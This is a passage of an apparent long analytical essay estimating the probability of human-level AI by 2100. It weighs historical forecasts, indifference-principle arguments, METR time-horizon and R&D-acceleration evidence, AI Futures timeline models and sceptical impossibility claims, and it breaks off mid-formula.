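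Chalmers's own timetable for emulation doesn't help much either. Replying to critics who thought the brain too complex, he guessed that scientists would be able to simulate individual cells and their connections very well by the end of this century. He allowed another century for the rest of the relevant structure and a third for the body and its surroundings, which takes us to about 2300. He meant this schedule to be conservative, and it is consistent with his main argument, which only required AI "within centuries". But his credence for 2100 has to come mostly from other routes to AI, or from the chance that his schedule is much too slow.

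He names artificial evolution and machine learning as other routes. Having several routes makes a real difference to the arithmetic. If there are four, each with a one-in-six chance of success by 2100, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (5/6)⁴ ≈ 52%

If the same obstacle would block all four routes, the chance is only 17%. In reality the routes are partly dependent, since a shortage of funding or computing power would hurt all of them. They also aren't equally well supported. The argument from evolution is that a blind process produced intelligence once, so a deliberate one should manage it too. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that observers will always find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet, even if it almost never does elsewhere. Because of this objection, Chalmers gave evolution a secondary role.

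The second premise, about effort, looked weaker in 2010 than it does now. In 2013 Muehlhauser listed a "tipping point in development incentives" among the events that could upset a forecast, comparing it to the launch of Sputnik. Two years later he suspected that such a tipping point had already been under way when he wrote. He cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had observed that industry had probably invested more in AI in the previous five years than governments had since the field began. Forecasts extrapolated from AI's first fifty years were therefore based on a period when few people funded the field.

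### Why neither early nor late

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Aaronson accepted the first, and he presumably knew that many people were working on AI. To bring his estimate down from thousands of years to a century or so, Muehlhauser has to show that Aaronson had no good grounds for thinking human-level AI was so far away, and he has to show the same about Yudkowsky's belief that it was close. He tries to do both by reviewing the available forecasting methods and finding all of them poor.

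One way to estimate the probability is to ask experts. People become good at predicting things when they get regular feedback, as weather forecasters do, but nobody has had feedback on predicting the first human-level AI.

Another method is to estimate how much computing the brain does and find the year when that much will be affordable. The estimates of the brain's computing power that Muehlhauser had seen differed by many orders of magnitude. The extrapolations he lists gave dates from about 2019 to 2087, depending on their assumptions, and one implied that enough hardware was already available for about $3 an hour.

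Hardware trends also leave out software, which can improve much faster. One production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988, but by 2003 it took about a minute. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of roughly 43,000. Other areas of software had hardly improved, so there was no general trend to extrapolate.

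It is especially hard to predict when new ideas will arrive. In the early 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert told an audience that probably all of them would see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that some would see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and that none would see a proof that √2 raised to the power √2 is transcendental. But the last of these was proved within a few years, Fermat's last theorem was not proved until 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis was still open when Muehlhauser wrote in 2013.

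Muehlhauser also lists possible disruptions that could make human-level machine intelligence arrive earlier or later. A breakthrough in neuroscience or a race between governments would speed it up, while a collapse of society or a decision not to build such machines would delay it. He couldn't tell which of these would happen or in what order.

This is a good argument against confidence in any particular decade. It is a weaker argument against confidence that AI will arrive at some point in a long period, because many of these uncertainties affect when it arrives much more than whether it does. Hilbert predicted the wrong order for the three proofs, but two of them did arrive within about 75 years.

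The fifth premise is that our ignorance rules out extreme probabilities. Nielsen supports it with a 1960 psychology experiment in which people who were 100% certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time. He thinks a probability of 0.01 would require deep insight into how human thought works and how it compares with computing. A probability of 0.99 would require confidence that no unknown bottleneck exists, and it would leave too little room for the collapse of civilisation, which he considers at least a few percent likely over a century.

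So the five premises support a range of about 0.1 to 0.9. They don't favour 0.5 over 0.3 or 0.8.

### What the stated intervals imply for 2100

Muehlhauser's 2013 rule sets two limits that are much weaker than the even chance it seems to suggest, and neither is for 2100. Under the rule, it is unreasonable to be 70% confident that AI is more than 100 years away, so a reasonable person must give it more than a 30% chance by 2113. It is also unreasonable to be 70% confident that AI is less than 30 years away, so the same person must give it less than a 70% chance by 2043. Someone could satisfy both limits by putting all of the required probability between 2101 and 2113, and so give AI no chance of arriving by 2100.

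Nobody would hold such a strange distribution, so suppose instead that the chance of arrival is the same every year. A person who barely meets the first limit, with 30% by 2113, would then give about 27% by 2100, and one who barely meets the second, with 70% by 2043, would give about 97%. The 2026 panel's 80% is well within that range.

The 2015 interval implies more. Muehlhauser didn't say how the remaining 30% was divided, but the simplest reading puts 15% before 10 years and 15% after 120. A common choice for waiting times is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. This allows for very long waits but not for negative ones. The median is then the geometric mean of the two ends of the interval:

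√(10 × 120) ≈ 34.6 years, or about 2050

In a bell curve, 15% lies more than 1.036 standard deviations above the middle. The standard deviation of the logarithm is therefore

ln(120 ÷ 10) ÷ (2 × 1.036) ≈ 1.20

From 2015, the year 2100 is 85 years away, which puts it this many standard deviations above the median:

ln(85 ÷ 34.6) ÷ 1.20 ≈ 0.75

About 77% of a bell curve lies below that point, so the interval implies a 77% chance by 2100. The same calculation with his alternative interval of 15 to 90 years gives a median of about 2052 and an 83% chance. The narrower interval gives a higher chance because it assigns less probability to very long waits.

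Muehlhauser may not have meant the two tails to be equal, though. In the same report he confidently predicts no HLMI within 10 years, and 15% is a lot for something he confidently rules out. If he gave it 5%, then 25% must fall after 120 years, which moves the median to about 2073 and lowers the probability by 2100 to 64%. The lognormal also gives no probability to HLMI never arriving, so any probability he gave to that would lower the probability by 2100 further.

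Karnofsky gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving in the 39 years up to 2060, but adds only about 17 percentage points for the next 40 years. His estimates therefore imply that if it hasn't arrived by 2060, it has only about a one-in-three chance of arriving by 2100. This makes sense for someone who doesn't know how hard the problem is, because four decades of failure by a well-funded field would be evidence that it is very hard.

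| Whose view | Milestone | What he said | Probability by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers, 2010 | As intelligent as an average human | More likely than not by 2100 | Over 50% |
| Nielsen, undated | Computers of at least human intelligence | 0.1 to 0.9 within 100 years | Roughly 10–90% |
| Muehlhauser for MIRI, 2013 | Human-level AI | Under 70% within 30 years, under 70% for more than 100 | About 27–97%, if the yearly chance is constant |
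| Muehlhauser, 2015 | HLMI, older sense | 70% interval of 10 to 120 years | About 64–83%, depending on the reading |
| Ord to 80,000 Hours, 2020 | Something more intelligent than humanity | About 50% this century | About 50% |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | Transformative AI | About two thirds by 2100 | About 67% |

Ord's estimate can therefore fairly be called roughly even, and perhaps Chalmers's can too. On most readings, Muehlhauser's 2015 interval implies a probability of about 75%, although he is usually remembered as agnostic.

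### Why ignorance doesn't give one half

One shortcut to a 50% estimate is to reason from ignorance. Under the *principle of indifference*, which goes back to Laplace and earlier writers on probability, people with no relevant evidence should divide their credence equally among the possibilities. Human-level AI either arrives by 2100 or doesn't, so each outcome gets 50%. Scott Alexander endorses something like this in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He writes that if you are totally uncertain whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", you should say 50%, and that any other number needs a specific case.

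Ignorance alone can't justify a 50% estimate for arrival by 2100, because the same reasoning would give 50% for any other date. Someone who knows nothing about AI would, for example, give 50% to arrival by 2050 and 50% to arrival by 2200. Those estimates imply zero chance of arrival between 2050 and 2200, and ignorance can't support such a confident claim.

The answer also depends on how one divides the possibilities. If they are "this century", "next century", "later" and "never", and all are given equal weight, this century gets 25%. If they are thirty centuries starting with this one, which would fit Aaronson's view, this century gets about 3%.

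Choosing a natural-looking scale doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that in 2010 someone knew only that human-level AI would take between 30 and 270 years, which roughly matches Chalmers's surprise at anything under three decades and his "within centuries". The year 2100 was 90 years away. If every arrival date in the range is equally likely, the chance by 2100 is

(90 − 30) ÷ (270 − 30) = 25%

But she could think about speed instead. Each year the field covers somewhere between 1/270 and 1/30 of the distance, and it needs to cover at least 1/90 to finish by 2100. If every speed in the range is equally likely, the chance is

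(1/30 − 1/90) ÷ (1/30 − 1/270) = 75%

She has learned nothing in between. A speed is just a waiting time turned upside down, and yet the probability has tripled.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed a way out of such puzzles: people with the same information should reach the same probabilities, however they describe the problem. A logarithmic scale meets that demand here. It treats the step from 30 to 60 years as equal to the step from 60 to 120, and it gives the same result for times and for speeds:

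ln(90 ÷ 30) ÷ ln(270 ÷ 30) = 50%

This apparent support for an even chance depends on the limits set on the wait. If the longest possible wait is 3,000 years, the probability falls to 24%. If the shortest is 10 years and the longest 270, it rises to 67%. Ignorance is no basis for choosing the limits, so they need some other justification.

Nielsen's ranges have the same problem. His essay was about the Singularity, which he broke into steps: human-level AI, then rapid self-improvement, then a transformed world. An anonymous commenter pointed out that anyone who gives each uncertain step a modest probability will get a lower total just by counting more steps. Nielsen had answered an earlier version of this objection by noting that splitting a step can't change its probability. That is true if the probabilities are consistent, but the commenter was objecting to the habit of giving every step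 the same modest range. Applied to human-level AI, this habit can produce almost any estimate. If human-level AI requires the right algorithms, enough computing power and no ban, and each has an even chance given the ones before, its probability is 12.5%. The probability rises to 94% if we instead assume four independent routes to it, each with an even chance.

The best reply is that the case for even odds doesn't depend on the principle of indifference, because some divisions are better supported than others. Giving each of the next ten centuries an equal 10% share, for example, implies that a field that has failed for nine centuries is certain to succeed in the tenth. Its chance would be one in ten in the first century, one in nine in the second if it failed in the first, and so on up to certainty. This is a very odd view of research, since long failure suggests, if anything, that a problem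 is hard. It is more natural to suppose that the chance of success in each century, given earlier failure, stays level or falls, in which case the first century gets the largest share.

This rules out the particular division that makes human-level AI by 2100 look most unlikely. It doesn't give the chance for the first century, which has to come from evidence about how hard the problem is and how much effort is going into it. Laplace's rule of succession can be used to estimate that chance from the record of failures alone. Alexander would probably agree, since he also rejects arguments that count up scenarios. He writes that if a hundred-mile alien ship approached Earth, listing 99 things it might do besides killing everyone wouldn't make it safe.

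Some scientists treat a dramatic claim as very unlikely until someone proves it. Ord thinks this may serve a social purpose, such as discouraging false alarms, but that it isn't how a rational person should form a belief: "You should take a realistic stance on everything." This is a fair answer to people who start near zero, but it doesn't support starting at a half. A critic of that habit warns in *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* that "uncertainty is not evidence".

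### A finding or a refusal?

In 2013, Muehlhauser plainly declined to be confident. He said his statement admitted that he could not predict AI, and he called declaring ignorance only the first step, to be followed by work to reduce it. Chalmers's "over one-half" is harder to classify. He argued that human-level AI would come within centuries, but conceded that the weakness of existing systems might count against its coming within years and perhaps decades. The year 2100 was nine decades away, between those two timescales, so neither argument settled the probability.

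Karnofsky's estimate of two thirds is the closest to a finding, because he based it on other estimates. He took a survey of AI researchers to imply a probability of about 70% by 2100. An estimate based on the cost of training a model as large as a human brain gave about 80%, and a calculation from little more than the field's age and investment gave 20%. He doesn't give a formula for combining them.

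Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, questioned the inputs to the brain-based estimate, arguing that machines and brains use computing power in completely different ways. He also argued that putting wide intervals around a median from a bad method doesn't make it sound, and that sometimes the correct answer is "I don't know". The objection applies to Muehlhauser's interval too, though less strongly, since he never claimed to have a method.

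Ord based his 50% partly on expert opinion. He put the typical AI expert at about 50% for this century, while Karnofsky read the survey evidence as 70%. The difference may come from which survey question each used, since researchers gave full automation of labour a much later date than HLMI. The typical expert on the 2026 panel is at 80%, so Ord's reasoning would now give a higher figure. Ord has since raised his own estimate, and the distribution he published in 2026 implies almost 90% by 2100, though for a somewhat different milestone.

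The whole debate has shifted toward shorter timelines, as Ord has. In the Forethought essay, his example of someone with long timelines is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a July 2026 interview, Ord argued that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. In 2010, that would have been a very mild claim for a cautious person to make.

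Most of the five premises are stronger now. Only the fourth has weakened, and the argument depended on it most. In 2015, people who doubted that HLMI was close could point out that the most general AI system couldn't beat the library of Atari 2600 games. In 2026, serious researchers argue about whether AGI has already arrived. This doesn't prove that the remaining problems are easy, but the evidence now favors "near" over "far", whereas it was more or less balanced when Chalmers wrote that nobody had come close.

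If the yearly chance stays constant, a 50% chance over the remaining 74 years is a little under 1% a year. That gives about 9% over the next ten years and 20% by 2050, half the 40% implied by the panel's median answers. Anyone who still estimates an even chance by 2100 would need to explain why those experts are so far off about the next quarter of a century.

Alternatively, she could accept the 40% by 2050 and add only ten points over the following fifty years. She would then be giving human-level AI only a one in six chance of arriving by 2100 if it hasn't arrived by 2050. To believe that, she would have to expect an obstacle that present methods can't overcome and that another fifty years of research probably wouldn't overcome either.

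Or she could think that people will probably stop the research. According to MIRI, Chalmers regarded disinclination as the most likely thing to slow progress towards AI, and it requires no technical obstacle. The earlier forecaster gave 90% by 2100 if nothing disrupts the research and 20% if something does. Her overall probability would fall to 50% if she put the chance of a disruption at about 57%.

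## The case that it is very likely, and probably soon

Some forecasters now give human-level AI roughly even odds of arriving before 2028. The best known of them work at the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research. In their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This means roughly that a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

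The second milestone is harder to reach than human-level AI, so their probability for human-level AI before 2028 should be at least as high. Suppose a forecaster gives 35% to arrival before 2028 and, if it doesn't happen, falls back on the expert panel's 80% for the rest of the century. Her total for 2100 is 87%. If she starts from 65%, it is 93%. (This is slightly generous, since an early failure ought to lower the 80% a little.)

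The companies' own statements are less exact. In September OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned on November 22 that AI could greatly speed up the development of new AI as early as 2027, according to *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026) in Taiwan's Liberty Times (自由時報). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called in September for the industry to slow down, according to Brinsa's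 *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

None of these statements gives a probability for 2100. Pachocki's 2027 is an earliest date, and OpenAI's March 2028 is a target. An automated AI researcher could also exist for some time before machines match people at law or teaching. But people who see the unreleased models evidently think automated research is a few years away at most, and anyone who agrees will find it hard to put the probability of human-level AI by 2100 much below 90% unless they expect a halt in AI development. Company leaders have an interest in making their products sound powerful, but Amodei and Pachocki both combined their warnings with calls for restraint, which would cost their companies money if acted on.

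### From brain-sized computers to task length

Older forecasts of this kind started from the brain. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms available then. Her lowest "biological anchor" was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, roughly 10²⁴ operations. Her highest was all the computation that nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, roughly 10⁴¹. She assigned probabilities to these and several anchors in between, then projected how fast algorithms would improve, chips would get cheaper and budgets would grow. Her median forecast for the arrival of a transformative model was around 2050.

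The two extreme anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, which is about 56 doublings. If the computing power that a developer could afford doubled every year, the choice of anchor alone could move the date by about 56 years.

Cotra now works at METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, and forecasters there and elsewhere mostly extrapolate from what AI can do. METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*. Its staff pay professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete more than a hundred tasks and record how long they take. Then they set an AI agent the same tasks and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time:

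P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An AI with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed at about half the tasks that take an expert two hours. It usually finishes them in much less than two hours, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours. By April 2026, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached 17.4 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The confidence interval for that figure is 8.5 to 55 hours, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the set has few very long tasks, and that for many of these METR has only estimates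 of how long a person would take.

Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% reliability was much shorter, about 3.1 hours. Those two figures imply that b is about 0.8, and the same curve would put its 99% horizon at three to four minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks to measure them, but the calculation shows how much the headline number depends on the accepted failure rate.

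The doubling time has been shrinking. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. According to *METR Time Horizons*, after METR revised its tasks in early 2026, the trend looked more like tenfold growth a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

### The threshold for automated coding

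To get a date from a trend, a forecaster also needs a threshold. The AI Futures forecasters first predict when there will be an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Nobody knows what time horizon that requires. The time horizon would have to double 3.3 times from 17.4 hours to reach a working month, and 6.8 times to reach a working year. At four months per doubling, reaching a working month would take 13 months and reaching a working year would take 27.

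For this reason Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, switched in August to a measure they call coding *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. (In the same update they judged that events were moving at about 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*.) They assume that the uplift minus one grows exponentially, because an uplift of 1 means no help at all. The wait is then

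months = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20. The doubling time applies to the uplift minus 1, which grows from 1 to 19 in 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. The table varies the doubling time and the threshold but keeps the same starting point.

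| Uplift needed | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20x | November 2027 | May 2028 | March 2030 |
| 32x | January 2028 | September 2028 | October 2030 |
| 200x | November 2028 | October 2029 | December 2032 |

With a doubling time of 5 months, raising the threshold tenfold delays the date by 17 months. Lengthening the doubling time to 10 months, with the original threshold, delays it by 21 months. Because growth is exponential, a large error in the threshold changes the date surprisingly little, which is one reason people who trust these trends are so confident.

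The date also depends on the figure used for today's uplift. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x, from a METR study of software developers, as something like a lower bound. If that is the true figure, the date moves to April 2030. A much higher figure comes from Anthropic staff, who informally told METR's researchers or colleagues that internal models gave a speed-up of about 12x. Cotra cites this figure for research work as a whole, but if it is used in the formula as the coding uplift in November 2026, only four months remain.

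Self-reports like these deserve suspicion. In Anthropic's surveys, employees' reported coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain above 1x doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because one unusually strong model had inflated the growth rate, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again to 5 months, partly in deference to other researchers. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions.

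Even large errors in these inputs make little difference to the forecast for 2100. The doubling time would have to be more than 17 years for a slower trend alone to push the 20x threshold past the end of the century. Someone who thinks human-level AI is unlikely by 2100 therefore has to expect the trend to stop, or believe that an AI could replace a company's programmers and still be very far from matching people at everything else.

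### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The table leaves out feedback. Once AI does much of the work of AI research, each improvement in AI should help bring about the next one sooner. For years this was only a theoretical possibility. The most direct evidence that it has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. A METR team worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

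The public part of the evidence is mostly a score called AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmarks. Since October 2025 it has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. One explanation is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier scores, and another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

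METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for "perhaps" 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025. AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training without human help.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR disclosed that it redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could accelerate other AI developers. Cotra notes that the redactions include METR's grounds for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, so outsiders can't judge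 the 80% figure.

How surprising the result is depends on which public figure is more accurate. Lifland and colleagues take METR's estimate to mean that AI alone is multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, which fits 2 raised to the power 0.8. Their most aggressive August forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November. But if the 1.4 from all developers' models is more accurate, AI's part is about 1.3 by the same calculation. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for this year, so that result would be largely unsurprising.

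### How the feedback would work

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers, as Cotra explains. A model's capability depends on its *effective compute*, the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must improve more than twice as fast to double the growth of effective compute. They would have to improve 3 times as fast if algorithms and hardware each contributed half of earlier progress, or 2.5 times as fast if algorithms contributed two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times because the share of progress that AI would speed up is uncertain.

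Researchers also need computing power to run their experiments. She assumes a simple formula from economics, the Cobb–Douglas function, in which labour and experiments matter equally:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × compute for experiments)

With compute unchanged, labour must become 4 to 9 times as productive for discoveries to come 2 to 3 times as fast. Sustaining that pace takes more labour every month, because researchers find the easiest ideas first. Cotra estimates about 10x, which she calls very uncertain. That is close to the 12x reported by Anthropic's staff, though both numbers could be wrong.

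This grows into an explosion only if better tools speed up research more than harder problems slow it down. Suppose, hypothetically, that one fixed advance in capability takes 12 months and each further advance of the same size takes 70% as long as the one before. The whole infinite series would then take 12 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 40 months. In practice some physical limit would stop it, but only after enormous progress. If each advance instead takes 110% as long as the last, progress slows down even though AI is still helping. The disagreement about 2027 is largely about whether the real figure is above or below 100%, and METR's estimate covers too short a period to settle it.

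Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of dating the Superhuman AI Researcher from the new evidence.

| What they extrapolated | Date |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The software speed-up that comes with each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
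| The speed-up that staff report in their own work | Mid-2028 |
| Their full model, keeping only simulated histories that reach 1.7x by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The close agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they rely heavily on data about one company. If Anthropic's figures are misleading, several of the methods will be wrong together. The February date also comes from keeping only the model runs that match the observed acceleration. The full model gave that acceleration a very low probability, and the forecasters themselves suspect something is wrong with the model. Selecting the matching runs doesn't fix the underlying problem. The forecasters' published estimate, sometime in 2027, is sensibly less exact than any row in the table.

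### Benchmarks and real work

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score the answers. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do eight hours of a professional's ordinary work, because the human times come from people new to the project and because AI does worse on messier tasks.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) compared the benchmark trend with figures OpenAI and Google have released about their internal research. An extrapolation from benchmarks implied that the best models on September 1 could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Naam calculates that the real figure was about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, which is 133 and 177 times shorter. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI complete 46% of research tasks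 that take two to four hours but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

METR's newest tests suggest something similar. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which gives results from a wider set of tasks, some requiring judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when the models were asked to design new tests of AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and that they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

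The usual reply is that a gap in level only delays the result. A factor of 133 is about seven doublings, which would take a little over two years if each took four months, or about four years at the older rate of one every seven months. METR has also found exponential growth in fields outside software, though from different starting levels. So if performance on real work follows the same trend from a lower starting level, Naam's data would refute a forecast of 2027 but would be little evidence against one of 2035.

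Naam's better argument is that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. If that continues, the gap will keep widening and can't be converted into a fixed delay. But this is four months of data from one company. Critics have also told him that some of the internal tasks may be impossible, and if a fifth of them are, no AI will ever complete more than 80% of them. He has a good case against reading the benchmark charts as forecasts of working ability, but he doesn't yet have a measured trend that points to a date anywhere near 2100.

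### Compute, data and closed books

Even if AI makes researchers ten times faster, they still have to wait for their experiments. In Cotra's formula, labour can substitute for compute with diminishing returns, so 100 times the labour on the same chips gives 10 times the discoveries. If labour can't substitute for compute at all, extra labour eventually adds nothing and the feedback stalls until more chips arrive. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027 for a more specific reason. Companies have been moving computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, and they can't keep increasing its share so quickly once it takes up a sizable part of their spending. The post still gives a median of three years to AGI.

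Data could also run short. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, which is why AI has improved so fast at coding and mathematics. It is harder to use for choosing a research direction, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That directly addresses worries about compute, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks behind it. In any case, a chip shortage is a better argument for a delay until 2035 than until 2105, because companies can build more chips.

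The secrecy is a more serious problem for the forecasts of 2027. Mowshowitz concedes that, with only the public models, someone could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying rate hasn't changed. The acceleration is clear only with the scores of unreleased models. METR also had reasons to be gentle with Anthropic, because it depends on companies for access and one member of the team had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks and turned it down.

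METR took no payment, however, and it has contradicted Anthropic before. In May it called the company's evidence about automated research inadequate, although it agreed that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that in November METR found it "plausible" that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July. Anthropic had publicly claimed in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", so METR's estimate did not simply repeat the company's publicity.

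In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration in three of four public measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which isn't evidence that AI was doing the research. Revenue is a useful check because it doesn't depend directly on benchmark scores. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of this acceleration comes from Anthropic, which has been growing about tenfold a year and now makes up more of the total. None of this public evidence confirms METR's figure of two.

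### Doubting 2027 without doubting 2100

A forecast of 2027 depends on METR's private evidence being sound, progress on checkable tasks carrying over to judgement, and the feedback speeding up research faster than the research gets harder, all within about a year. A forecast of 2100 could still be right if any of these failed, because researchers would have another seventy years to solve the problem.

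Lifland's own forecast from August shows the difference. His median for the Automated Coder was January 2030, but he didn't reach 90% until October 2070. Even so, he was more confident that it would arrive this century than most of the experts on the panel are about AGI.

Someone much more sceptical can reach a similar place. Say she gives human-level AI only a 15% chance before 2028 and, if it hasn't arrived, 3% in each year from 2028 to 2100. Her probability for the century is

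1 − 0.85 × 0.97⁷³ ≈ 91%

Her estimate depends on the yearly chance staying at 3%. If she thinks that failure up to 2050 would show the problem to be much harder than it looks, she might halve the yearly chance from then on, which would lower her total to 80%, the same as the panel's. So someone who doubts that human-level machine intelligence will arrive by 2027, but still puts its probability by 2100 above 90%, has to believe that a few decades of failure would be only weak evidence that the problem is harder than it looks. That is a judgement about the remaining problems, and no existing trend measures it.

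She also has to believe that people won't stop developing AI. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A ten-year pause would lower her estimate from 91% to about 88%, and a permanent halt would lower it far more. The earlier example used a 15% chance of a disruption and a 20% chance of human-level AI if one occurs. With those figures, even if human-level AI were certain without a disruption, its overall probability would be only 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.20, or 88%.

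## The case that it is unlikely this century, or much later than most expect

People who think human-level AI is unlikely by 2100 disagree about why. Some think it can't be built, while others think it is possible but requires ideas that nobody has had yet. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to keep improving quickly but to take many decades to replace people at work. Still others expect humanity to stop the research, or to cause a catastrophe before finishing it. A person can hold any one of these views and reject the rest, and each affects a forecast differently.

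### Impossible for mathematical reasons

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make the most absolute claim, that AI will never surpass people. University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher* (2022) summed up their view as "not by 2025, not ever". They argue that human intelligence is a capability of the brain, a complex dynamic system, and that nobody can model such systems mathematically. Smith said that overcoming this would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. The second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps the same core argument.

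Landgrebe and Smith may be right that nobody will ever predict a particular brain exactly. But a machine only has to match what people do, and a chess program beats every grandmaster without containing a model of any grandmaster's brain. They could answer that most work, unlike chess, has no fixed rules. That answer is weaker now than it was in 2022, because machines have learned to hold conversations, write software and prove difficult theorems without a revolution in mathematics.

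In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues claim to have formally proved that creating human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They conclude that anything companies build in the short run is "at best" a decoy.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with what a person did in it. From these she has to find a program, no longer than some fixed limit, that picks suitable behaviour slightly more often than random guessing would:

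P(program's behaviour is suitable) ≥ (suitable behaviours ÷ possible behaviours) + ε

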